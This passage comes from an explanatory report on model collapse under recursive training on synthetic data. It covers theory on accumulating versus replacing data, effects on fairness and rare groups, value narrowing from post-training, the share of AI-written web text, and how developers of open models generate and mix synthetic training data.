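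To test the theory on language models, Dohmatob and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on a remake of TinyStories mixed with synthetic stories, which made up from 0.1 to 100 percent of the data. Even moderate synthetic shares slowed the gains from more data. The researchers expect these gains to stop eventually, but the experiment showed only slower gains.

Results from larger-scale pretraining are mixed. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), one round of training on synthetic data doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Training on human web text mixed with model-written rephrasings of web text lowered the loss faster than training on human text alone. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch often hurt, even when mixed with a large proportion of human text. In the formula, $c^2$ is probably smaller for rephrasings, because their content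 still comes from a person.

### When accumulation fails

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked what properties a model needs for accumulation to work. They studied maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the version of a model that makes the training data most probable. Language models are trained to predict text on the same principle. Barzilai and Shamir proved that the error stays within a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, even as the human share of the data goes to zero, provided that the batch size grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

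The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in a model's internal numbers changes its predictions only slightly. Without it, a model can learn human data very well and still collapse one generation later, even with all the human data still in the training set.

The example starts with real data spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also put some weight on a region between 2 and 3, where there are no real data, and can place a spike there that gets extremely thin as the weight increases. The first model is nearly perfect, but by chance it gives that region a tiny probability. When it generates $n$ samples, there is a fixed chance, however large $n$ is, that at least one lands there. The second model can then make that sample enormously probable by putting a thin spike on it, but this requires much more weight on the false region, which ruins the fit everywhere else.

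Barzilai and Shamir call the example artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. But the example does show that keeping human data isn't enough by itself. The training method must also not overreact to a few strange synthetic items.

### How much human data is enough?

Several papers from 2026 treat the share of human data as something developers could control. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a common type of image generator. In each round, the model trains on a mix of fresh real samples and its own samples. With 90 percent fresh data, the distribution remained stable throughout. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) analyses mixed training with the Fisher-Rao metric, which measures how easily data could tell two distributions apart. It concludes that preventing collapse takes more human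 data than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares are not enough.

That seems to conflict with accumulation, where the human share can fall to 1 percent and below. The example of the mean largely resolves the conflict. Suppose that each model trains on $n$ samples, of which a share $\alpha$ are fresh human answers and the rest come from the newest model only. The squared error then settles at

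$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-(1-\alpha)^2}$$

Dohmatob and colleagues derive the same factor for regression when developers keep regenerating the synthetic part of a mixture. With $n=100$, the error is $0.010\,\sigma^2$ at a human share of 90 percent, $0.013\,\sigma^2$ at 50 percent, $0.053\,\sigma^2$ at 10 percent and $0.50\,\sigma^2$ at 1 percent. A small fixed share stops the error from growing, but only after it has become large.

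Under accumulation, 1 percent of the data are also human after 100 rounds, but the error is only $0.016\,\sigma^2$. The difference is that the other 99 percent comes from all earlier models instead of just the newest one. The human share needed therefore depends on the age of the synthetic data, the batch size and how much error is acceptable.

Other research supports the view that several conditions matter together. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, attribute the field's inconsistent results to differences in both model architecture and the share of human data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep, and how the sample size changes over time.

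Whether each model starts from its predecessor's weights can matter too. In *SIGMA* (2026), language models trained on mixtures of real and synthetic passages, and in one version each generation inherited the weights of the one before. In that version, the models' predictions grew more and more confident, and around generation 20 whole kinds of text began to disappear from their output. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no leading company that had built a frontier model on its predecessor's weights.

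### Eight definitions of collapse

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to define "model collapse". The table lists the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found, and what the evidence suggests about each when synthetic data is added to human data instead of replacing it.

| What counts as collapse | Does accumulation prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Yes, in the language-model experiments |
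| Error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | No |
| Error grows without limit | Yes, for smooth models with random errors |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Yes, for a bell curve |
| Extra data help less than real data would | No, if a fixed share comes from a source that stays flawed |
| Separate groups in the data vanish or blur together | Unclear |
| Rare items disappear | Unclear, and the face generator is a bad sign |
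| The model generates things unlike any real data | Unclear |

The last three are unclear because research on accumulation has mostly measured average error. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the other kinds of collapse to how data accumulate. They think catastrophic or endlessly growing error is unlikely in practice, but they expect models to lose some rare data.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues tested accumulation by training a generator of face images on a fixed set of real photographs plus a growing number of synthetic ones. The generator's error levelled off at twice its original value. Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted this result in the opposite way from Alemohammad and colleagues. The plateau supports Gerstgrasser and colleagues on the narrow question of whether the decline continues, but the generator had clearly become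 worse, which is what Alemohammad and colleagues meant by collapse.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. After 100 rounds of accumulation with 100 samples each, the dataset used to estimate the mean contains 10,000 samples. If all of them were human, the squared error would be $0.0001\,\sigma^2$. The actual error is over 160 times as large, so the model has collapsed by this standard, although its error has almost stopped growing. This comparison is more useful to a developer who could obtain 10,000 human samples than to one who could obtain only 100.

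### What a bounded error means

The $\pi^2/6$ bound applies to random errors, but not to a consistent bias. Suppose the average of every synthetic batch is too high by $b$, perhaps because the generation method favours agreeable answers. Round $i$ then moves the estimate by $b/i$, and the total drift grows without limit. It is about $4b$ after 100 rounds and $13b$ after a million. Accumulation still helps a great deal, because replacement would produce a drift of $99b$ after 100 rounds.

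This slow growth also requires batches of constant size. If each new batch were as large as all earlier data combined, every round would move the estimate by $b/2$, and the drift would grow steadily. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an image study in which quality fell despite accumulation, but apparently only when each batch was twice as large as all earlier data combined. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that when each batch replaces the earlier data, developers with a biased estimate must increase the sample size even faster than they would without bias to prevent collapse.

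Drift from random errors stops growing, and with large batches it levels off very low. With a million samples per batch, the squared error never exceeds two millionths of $\sigma^2$. About 61 percent of the limiting squared error comes from the first model's sampling error, which would be there without any synthetic data.

But more rounds of accumulation don't remove the error. Each new batch is centred on the latest model's estimate, so nothing pulls the estimate back towards the human mean unless developers add new human data. If the scale measured a moral attitude, the models would settle a small distance from the average attitude of the people they learned from.

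## What can disappear while average performance holds?

The results on accumulation mostly concern average error, and an average can stay flat or improve while a model gets much worse for a small group.

### Average risk and tail risk

A model's average risk is its expected error over all requests, with each kind weighted by how common it is. Its tail risk is its expected error on the rare requests alone. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of requests and the model's error rate on that group is $r_g$, then

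$$R_{\text{average}} = \sum_g p_g\, r_g, \qquad R_{\text{tail}} = r_{\text{rare}}$$

Take a model with two groups of users, one making 98 percent of requests and the other 2 percent:

| | Error for the 98% group | Error for the 2% group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% | 10.2% |
| New model | 8% | 60% | 9.0% |

The new model has a lower average error than the old one, although its error rate for the small group has tripled. Even if it got every case in the small group wrong, its average error would be 9.8 percent, still lower than the old model's. Each percentage point of improvement on the large group offsets a 49-point decline on the small one.

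*Context Collapse* (2026) calls it "coverage collapse" when models handle common cases but fail on rare ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern when it broke down a language model's results on school mathematics problems by skill. After fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data, the model improved at several skills that were already strong, such as problems about money, and got worse at weakly supported ones.

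### Fairness collapse

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) looked for this kind of hidden damage in how a model treats men and women. They trained a small language model (Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters) on 27,752 short professional biographies written by people, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the resulting text was still written by people. In few-shot generation, it was given three real biographies from a profession and wrote another.

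The experiment compared three ways of continuing training. Human-only training kept using the real biographies. In iterative regeneration, the latest model wrote a new dataset each round, but every training run started from the same early checkpoint. Recursive contamination also replaced the dataset each round, but it continued training the latest model, so changes could build up in the model's weights as well as in the data.

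To measure bias, the researchers showed each model real biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the person's true profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession $c$, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women, then combined the differences:

$$\text{Gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\left(\text{accuracy}_{c,\,\text{men}} - \text{accuracy}_{c,\,\text{women}}\right)^2}$$

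The table gives this gap in percentage points, along with accuracy on the profession task and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Training | Gender gap | Profession accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after one round on human text | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| Human-only, last round | 12.6 | 74.3% | 34.6% |
| Iterative regeneration, seeded, last round | 17.9 | 78.0% | 39.1% |
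| Iterative regeneration, few-shot, last round | 18.9 | 81.8% | 37.3% |
| Recursive contamination, seeded, last round | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Recursive contamination, few-shot, last round | 13.5 | 71.7% | 24.6% |

The few-shot version of iterative regeneration comes closest to the two-group example. By its fourth round, profession accuracy had risen to 83.4 percent and the gender gap to 19.7 points. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have preferred this model to the original. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points with human-only training, so extra training alone doesn't explain the increase.

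The broader claim, that fairness declines before ordinary measures show trouble, has weaker support. Proskurina and colleagues point out that perplexity improved while bias grew, but they measured perplexity on each round's training data. A model that predicts its predecessor's writing well isn't necessarily any better at predicting people's writing. MMLU scores fell under human-only training too. Another of their bias measures, the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to men's and women's biographies, widened almost as much on human text as on synthetic text.

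In the few-shot version of recursive contamination, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank. By the end, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, and its accuracy on professions had fallen by more than 8 points. The gap may have shrunk because the model had become too poor at the task to treat people differently, so a small gap is a good sign only if the model can still do the task.

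Some of the damage was to rare cases. About nine in ten of the nurses in the test data are women, and under seeded recursive contamination the model's accuracy gap in favour of female nurses grew from 9 points to 43. But the gap in favour of male professors also grew, from 22 points to 31, and the loss of rare cases can't explain that because women are nearly half of the professors. A stereotype already present in the model got stronger, and consistent biases of this kind accumulate faster than sampling noise. The results are also noisy. For fashion models, the gap went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's in a single round.

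### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

A developer trying to protect a rare group would want to know in advance whether it will survive. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) forecast six rounds of recursive training from separate single rounds, which takes far less compute than running the whole chain many times.

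Their method splits the problem in two. Probability theory gives the exact chance that the next training set will contain a given number of rare items, if the previous model's output is known. Single training runs then measure how well a model reproduces the rare group after seeing that number of examples. In simplified form, the risk that the group is lost after six rounds is

$$R = \mu\, P^6\, h$$

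where $\mu$ lists the probability of each possible starting count, $P$ gives the chance of moving from one count to another in a round, and $h$ gives the chance that a model trained on each count fails. Failure means that the most typical members of the group have fallen below half their original share.

A group's typical members can become rarer even when the group's overall share holds. In one test, the data were small pictures of clothing, four-fifths T-shirts and one-fifth bags. Each generation trained on 72 fresh real images and 56 from the previous model, and the researchers added random noise to the codes from which the model drew its images. After six rounds, an image classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, so a developer who only counted bags would have seen no loss. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share, compared with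 82 percent without the noise. The noise had turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier counted as bags, and had blurred typical bags into odd ones.

The forecasts were good. With noise, the method predicted that 34.6 percent of chains would fail, and 35.4 percent did. Without noise, it predicted 10.9 percent, and 8.9 percent failed. Across ten kinds of model trained on simple two-dimensional data, the average error was under 6 percentage points for nine and 16 points for the tenth, whose output contained more outliers each round. Single-round tests couldn't anticipate this buildup over several rounds.

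Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on images and toy data. It also requires someone to name the rare group and define its typical members beforehand, which is easy for bags but much harder for a moral outlook.

### Drift toward what is easy to learn

Chance explains why rare items go missing, but not what a model puts in their place. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) explains this using iterated learning, an idea from the study of how languages change. In iterated learning, each learner picks up a language or a pattern from the previous learner's output. If the learners follow Bayes' rule, the chain ends up reflecting their prior, meaning what they were inclined to believe before they saw any data, instead of the original data. In experiments where people passed on a relationship between two quantities, the chains converged on a rising straight line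 whatever relationship they started with.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea on two models with 7 billion parameters over ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on those passages alone to get the next generation. They sorted 50 types of sentence construction by frequency. The rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its variety, measured by entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context and the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for those that depend only on grammar.

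In the experiment, irregular verb forms declined by 43 percent. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Sampling can remove "wrung" from the data, but only a learner that favors rules would replace it with "wringed". If values behave the same way, a model that has lost a rare moral view will still answer the question by following its general pattern, and the answer will probably sound fluent and confident. This extension to values is speculative, since the experiment measured only language.

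The match between sentence structure and meaning became more systematic for three generations, then fell below its starting level. The same happened when training started from artificially regular text, so cleaning up messy data doesn't fully explain the early rise. Keeping the 70 percent of passages that a larger model rated most useful for tasks like answering questions prevented the later fall, while keeping a random 70 percent did not.

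Part of the loss probably comes from how the models generated text. The default settings made likely words even more likely and excluded the least likely ones, much as beam search did in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. Reducing randomness also sped up the changes.

How values drift depends heavily on the prior. Each generation in this experiment started from a model pretrained on human text, so its prior was largely human. A chain that drifts toward such a prior might end up with conventional human attitudes. If each generation instead started from a heavily post-trained model, the chain might drift toward whatever the post-training favoured.

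### What one round of post-training removes

Models can narrow a great deal without any recursion. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If answers $a$ and $b$ have rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, the best policy under this objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}\; e^{\beta (r_a - r_b)}$$

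where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often and one has a reward advantage of 0.1, perhaps because slightly more raters preferred it. With $\beta = 10$, the trained model favours that answer by 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 50$, it favours it by 148 to 1. Random copying gives a minority answer a chance of survival equal to its share, but strong reward training nearly eliminates it in one round.

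In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on mixtures of survey answers from two demographic groups, such as people with different religions or levels of education. They chose questions on which the two groups' majority answers differed. On questions covered in training, all five combinations of post-training methods pushed the models further toward the better-represented group than its share of the mixture justified. When the models reasoned before answering, the effect was much weaker and their answers roughly matched the mixture.

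Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon took that side by default, even on topics absent from training. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to, mostly because they had stopped recognising which answer belonged to it. Training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly in place, so much of the knowledge was still there or easy to relearn.

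Evidence from ready-made models is more mixed. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared five models aligned with human or AI feedback with five similar models without that training. They had each model play many different people and asked, for example, which colour goes with a word. Their measure compares the variation within one person's answers to the variation between people. Real people scored 15.8 and no model came close. Alignment lowered the score by about another 0.5 on average, with some exceptions among the Gemma models, so most of the gap between models and people was present without alignment.

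A second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. People disagree more about politicians than about animals, but the simulated populations mostly didn't show this difference. Murthy and colleagues warn of a trade-off between alignment and diversity of opinion, though the colour and similarity tasks provide only indirect evidence about opinions. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that alignment slightly reduced, or did not reduce, the diversity of arguments that appeal to values. It measured how repetitive the arguments were, not how many moral positions they covered.

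Loss through post-training differs from loss over generations mainly in whether anything remains to recover. Post-training mostly changes which answer a model gives by default, and other answers may remain in its weights. When synthetic data replaces the earlier training data, an item missing from the synthetic data is missing from everything the next model trains on. The two kinds of loss can combine if a developer uses a post-trained model to write the next training set and never asks it for other views, because the next model then learns mainly from the default answers.

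Using several models to write the data might help. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on answers from people, from one model, or from four models. Using four models instead of one reduced narrowing and made the fine-tuned models better at predicting human text. But the gain in variety was small next to the effect of human data. The original small Llama model had a perplexity of 1.26 on the output of its copy trained on one model's answers, 1.38 with four models' answers, and 2.68 with human answers, so using four models closed less than a tenth of the gap between one model and people. If all four models had learned to favour the same side of a moral question, pooling their answers wouldn't bring back the other side.

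### From rare text to rare values

Recursive training might erase minority moral views while preserving the values that nearly everyone shares. In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue for the first of these effects. They expect collapse to strengthen dominant viewpoints and to remove those of communities with little text online first. Their own evidence is a preliminary test with GPT-2, in which less common languages shifted most when synthetic sentences replaced real ones, so the claim about viewpoints is an inference from a result about languages. They also consider whether collapse could be beneficial, because it might remove errors and prejudices that have little basis in reality.

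Sampling alone is unlikely to eliminate most minority views. A view expressed in 1 percent of a million passages occurs 10,000 times, and by the formula of Suresh and colleagues, a view that common is almost certain to survive 100 rounds of copying. A particular argument for the view that occurs only 10 times has an 18 percent chance of surviving that long. For example, a model might still mention pacifism long after it had lost the best reasons for it, much as the image generator kept making bags while the typical ones faded. None of the experiments discussed here has tested this for moral views.

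Biased selection is a bigger danger, and it can affect views that are far from rare in human writing. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an opinion in 40 percent of the training answers was under-represented afterwards because it was the less common answer to its question. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) offers some evidence about a value that few people stress. It reports that training a model to be helpful weakened a concern for animals that earlier training had instilled, and suggests that the same would probably happen to any narrowly held value that later training doesn't reinforce.

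Some indirect evidence supports the second half of the conclusion, that shared values survive. Common constructions and verbs lasted longest in the cultural-evolution experiment, and a norm like keeping promises is also common, since it is implicit in an enormous number of texts. But being common doesn't protect a value from training that pushes against it. Dierking and colleagues could move a model to either side of a disagreement, even when it initially leaned the other way.

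Recursive training may also preserve common patterns in human writing that people would not endorse. Most people would say that a model should recognise a male nurse as readily as a female one, yet text often associates nursing with women. In the biography experiment, that association grew stronger and treatment became less equal.

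## How do developers use synthetic data in practice?

Some machine-written text gets into training data by accident, because people publish it on websites that developers later copy. Developers also generate synthetic data on purpose, choosing which model writes it and from what material. Much of the worry about collapse concerns the accidental text, but training sets whose makers publish figures probably contain more of the deliberate kind.

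### Machine-written text on the web

Much of the web text in training sets comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of pages roughly once a month. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 crawls and ran them through Open Pangram, a program that scores text for signs of AI writing. In the July 2026 crawl, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them.

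Old pages lower that figure. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent. But Pew Research Center, which ran the study, says in its methodology that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and that they aren't a random subset.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new pages. They sampled the Internet Archive for each of 33 months and tested the longest paragraph of each English page, leaving out pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35 percent of newly published websites looked AI-generated or AI-assisted. The match with Pew's 35 percent is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure covers everything dated since late 2022, while this one covers only new pages in 2025. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, so their estimates may have the same errors.

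Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24 percent of all pages in the August 2026 crawl, and 33 percent of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, much more than Pew found. They also used Open Pangram, with a second detector for English, but corrected for the errors of both. To count false alarms, they ran the detectors on crawls from 2019 to 2021, when people had written almost everything. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages from those years and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. It caught about 72 percent of known machine-written text in English but only 36 percent in other languages.

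If a detector catches a share $s$ of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones, the true share $p$ follows from the flagged share $r$:

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Pew's version flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also caught 72 percent of machine text, correcting for both errors raises its estimate from 10 percent to about 13 percent, still far below 33 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from two choices. Pew's cut-off produced fewer false alarms, so it probably missed more machine text. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, about 42 percent of the pages Common Crawl had copied. These results suggest that between a tenth and a third of English pages were at least partly AI-generated by the summer of 2026. The share is rising faster than before, by about 8 percentage points a year across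 all languages since January 2025.

Dolezal and colleagues found that pages classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant evidence that factual errors or stylistic uniformity had increased as AI text spread. The positive tone is the kind of consistent bias that accumulates over generations of models.

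### Share of production and share of use

AI-generated content can make up a large share of uploads but only a small share of what people use. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. At that rate, real listening to AI tracks would be under half a percent of all streams.

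Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI music's low share of listening to the company's policy of keeping detected AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners' taste isn't the only reason. The gap between how much AI music is uploaded and how much is played therefore depends on someone continuing to filter it.

Text training sets are also selected from the web rather than sampled at random. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. In the highest-ranked group, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent in the lowest-ranked group. The figure was about 6 percent for American government and university domains and nearly 30 percent for .com. A developer who favours well-connected institutional sites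 will take in much less AI text than one who copies everything.

The age of web data also matters. For one dataset, the chipmaker NVIDIA used 110 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to mid-2025, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Common Crawl published only 36 snapshots between ChatGPT's release and August 2026, so at least 74 of the 110 predate ChatGPT and contain almost no machine-generated text.

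### Filtering machine text and securing human text

Developers could also run a detector over new pages and discard the ones it flags. At the error rates above for English-only pages, this would remove about 27 percent of the pages and cut the machine-written share from 33 to about 12 percent. It would also remove 4.5 percent of the human-written pages, and over a quarter of those on bilingual sites. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms clustered on particular websites, so filtering could remove whole sites of human writing from the data.

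*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) detects synthetic text in batches of documents, so that errors on single documents average out. The program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how much the batch differs from a sample of text that predates widespread AI. In small tests, the scores correctly ranked batches by how much synthetic text they contained. But the contaminated text caused no measurable loss of accuracy in a model fine-tuned on it, so Myakala and colleagues couldn't show that removing it helps. Removing more text than was actually synthetic risked doing harm.

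Another approach is to collect and protect writing whose human origin is fairly certain. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, lists among its sources old books, American court opinions and patents, proceedings of the European Parliament, scientific papers and Wikipedia. When the same document appears in several sources, the developers keep the copy from the specialist collection over the one from a general web crawl. NVIDIA, which used to rewrite only its best-rated web documents, has had to move on to the next quality tier. It also had a model translate documents from other languages into English. Dolezal and colleagues prefer cryptographic records that prove a person made something, since they don't expect after-the-fact detection to be enough.

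Companies may guard human ratings more closely than human-written text. Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data, in which people choose between answers, as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that AI-generated preferences work about as well.

### What developers generate on purpose

Developers mainly make synthetic data in four ways, which leave different parts of the work to people:

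| Method | What people still supply | What models supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting documents | Source documents, with their topics and facts | Wording, format and tone |
| Writing textbooks, questions or tasks | Topics, instructions and sometimes background documents | Content and wording |
| Distilling a stronger model's answers | Some of the questions, and the data that shaped the stronger model | Answers, and often more questions and ratings |
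| Keeping solutions that pass a check | Tests, reference answers or rules | Attempted solutions, and sometimes the checking |

Rewriting stays closest to human writing. NVIDIA rewrote that next tier of documents using five different instructions, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Rewriting can still lose a great deal. In an experiment in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model turned web documents into Wikipedia-style articles, and the average length fell from 1,243 tokens to 708. Some of the lost text was surely clutter, but asides, jokes and arguments with other users don't fit an encyclopedia article either. The researchers kept the original documents in the training mix, so the model they trained could still learn from both.

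Writing new material from scratch gives a model more control over the content. The K2 developers found that at trillions of tokens, synthetic data easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns. To prevent this, they independently varied several attributes of each request, such as its concept. For programming tasks alone, this gave about 66 billion possible combinations. They also gave the model documents retrieved from an index of 994 million web pages. Repetitive text compresses to a smaller size, so they compressed their final data to test it and found that it compressed much like natural web text and code.

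Compression detects repeated wording, but it could miss a million essays that differ in every sentence and all express the same opinion. This matters when the subject is moral. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists a synthetic collection meant to improve, among other things, factual recall and performance on "moral scenarios". Anyone who makes such a collection has to decide, or let a model decide, which answers count as right.

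In distillation, a stronger model also writes the answers that another model trains on. Lambert says that stronger models now write better example answers at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The datasets have grown accordingly. Alpaca, an early dataset from 2023, had 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had around 10 billion tokens.

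In a newer version that Lambert describes, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token. If $p_{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_{\text{student}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a token after the same preceding text, the training signal for that token is

$$A = \ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

The student becomes more likely to write a token when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely when the teacher assigns it a lower one. This step needs no human text, except perhaps the question. People influence the outcome through what the teacher learned from them and through the benchmarks developers use to judge the student.

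The last method works best where correctness is easy to test. A model attempts a problem many times, a program runs the resulting code or compares the answer with a known one, and only successful attempts go into the training set. People no longer write the reasoning, but they still largely decide what counts as a successful attempt.

Developers check synthetic pretraining data less often than one might expect. The K2 developers left most of theirs unverified. They argue that a solution containing "2+2=5" has one wrong token among thousands of useful ones, and that discarding it would waste good text and reduce variety. They removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops.

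This argument is reasonable for scattered arithmetic slips but weaker for values, where the generating model may make the same questionable judgement in every document.

Automatic checks also have gaps. After training had begun on Nemotron 3 Nano, its developers discovered that their quality filters had given high scores to uninformative translations, including advertisements and everyday conversations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a later project in which a model translated English documents into Indian languages. Translations that failed a check were rewritten and checked again. People reviewed samples to improve the instructions and checks, but did not read every document.

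### One pipeline from start to finish

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a very large-scale rewriting pipeline. The training-data company DatologyAI made the dataset for Trinity Large, an open language model.

DatologyAI selected high-quality documents from web collections, then used a model to rewrite them as questions and answers, give them a more instructive tone, or reorganise them to pack in more information. This produced about 6.5 trillion tokens. Similar methods added roughly 1 trillion tokens in other languages and 0.8 trillion tokens of code, for a total of about 8.3 trillion.

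The synthetic text was part of a mix of 20 trillion tokens, divided into three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion. Later phases contained more code, mathematics and science, and less general web text. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from the three phases in the same proportions.

Suppose one of the selected pages is a furious post by a tenant whose landlord kept the deposit. The rewrite might consist of the question "When can a landlord keep a deposit?" and a calm, accurate answer. The topic and facts still come from a person, but the rewrite leaves out the tenant's anger and view that the landlord behaved shamefully. A model trained on both versions can learn the law and the tenant's reaction, while a model trained only on the rewrite learns just the law.

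Other developers give comparable figures:

| Model | Training tokens | Disclosed synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion, from a mix of 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion tokens generated for the Trinity datasets |
| K2-Horizon, four of six models | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion tokens |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | About 70% from NVIDIA's partly synthetic Nemotron data |

Synthetic tokens made up about 40 percent of Trinity's largest data mix and 45 percent of K2-Horizon's, assuming they all went into those mixes. Nearly 17 percent of the K2 corpus is worked solutions with explicit reasoning, which people rarely write out at such length.

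The figure for Motif 3, from *Motif 3* (2026), shows how one company's synthetic data ends up in another's model. NVIDIA did its recent rewriting with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Motif's developers then used all of NVIDIA's released pretraining data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers took most of their web data from the same family of NVIDIA datasets. They repeated the best-rated and synthetic parts several times and left out the large pool of medium-quality pages.

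Models from different companies can share a teacher model that none of those companies built, such as Qwen3, and a quirk in Qwen3's output could spread to all of them.

### How this compares with the laboratory

These developers all use synthetic data alongside natural text rather than as a replacement for it. They still train on trillions of tokens of natural text, most rewrites start from a human document, and each project can return to the old web crawls. The severe collapse seen when each model learns only from its predecessor's output is therefore a poor forecast for their models.

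Accumulation is closer to what developers do, but they also constantly discard data, as the German-English project did with its medium-quality pages. They often use another company's model to generate the synthetic data, and they add new human material such as recent code. They also added synthetic data in far larger batches than the theory assumes, taking it from a small share of the corpus to nearly half within a few years.

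A constant human share may be the better approximation. If 55 percent of the data is human and every round adds the same bias, the eventual drift is 1.8 times the bias from one round, by the formula at the start of this report. If AI also wrote a quarter of the text counted as human, the factor rises to about 2.4. The drift is bounded in both cases, but a large single-round bias would still matter. Rewriting might reduce that bias by tying each synthetic document to a human one.

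Small experiments can also mislead developers about large models. The K2 developers compared three mixtures of data and forecast that the one that worked best for models with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and example conversations helped small models quickly, while ordinary web text became more useful as models grew. But the forecast gap between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points on an average of benchmarks, and none of those benchmarks was chosen to detect a change in values.

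All these figures come from developers of open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable token counts for their leading models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the training data is synthetic, which models wrote it, how many model generations separate it from a human author, or what the filters rejected. Lambert notes that laboratories often train a large model and use it only internally, to produce training data for other models. The most influential teacher model in a line of models may therefore be one that nobody outside the company has tested.

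## What happens when people or programs choose which outputs to train on?

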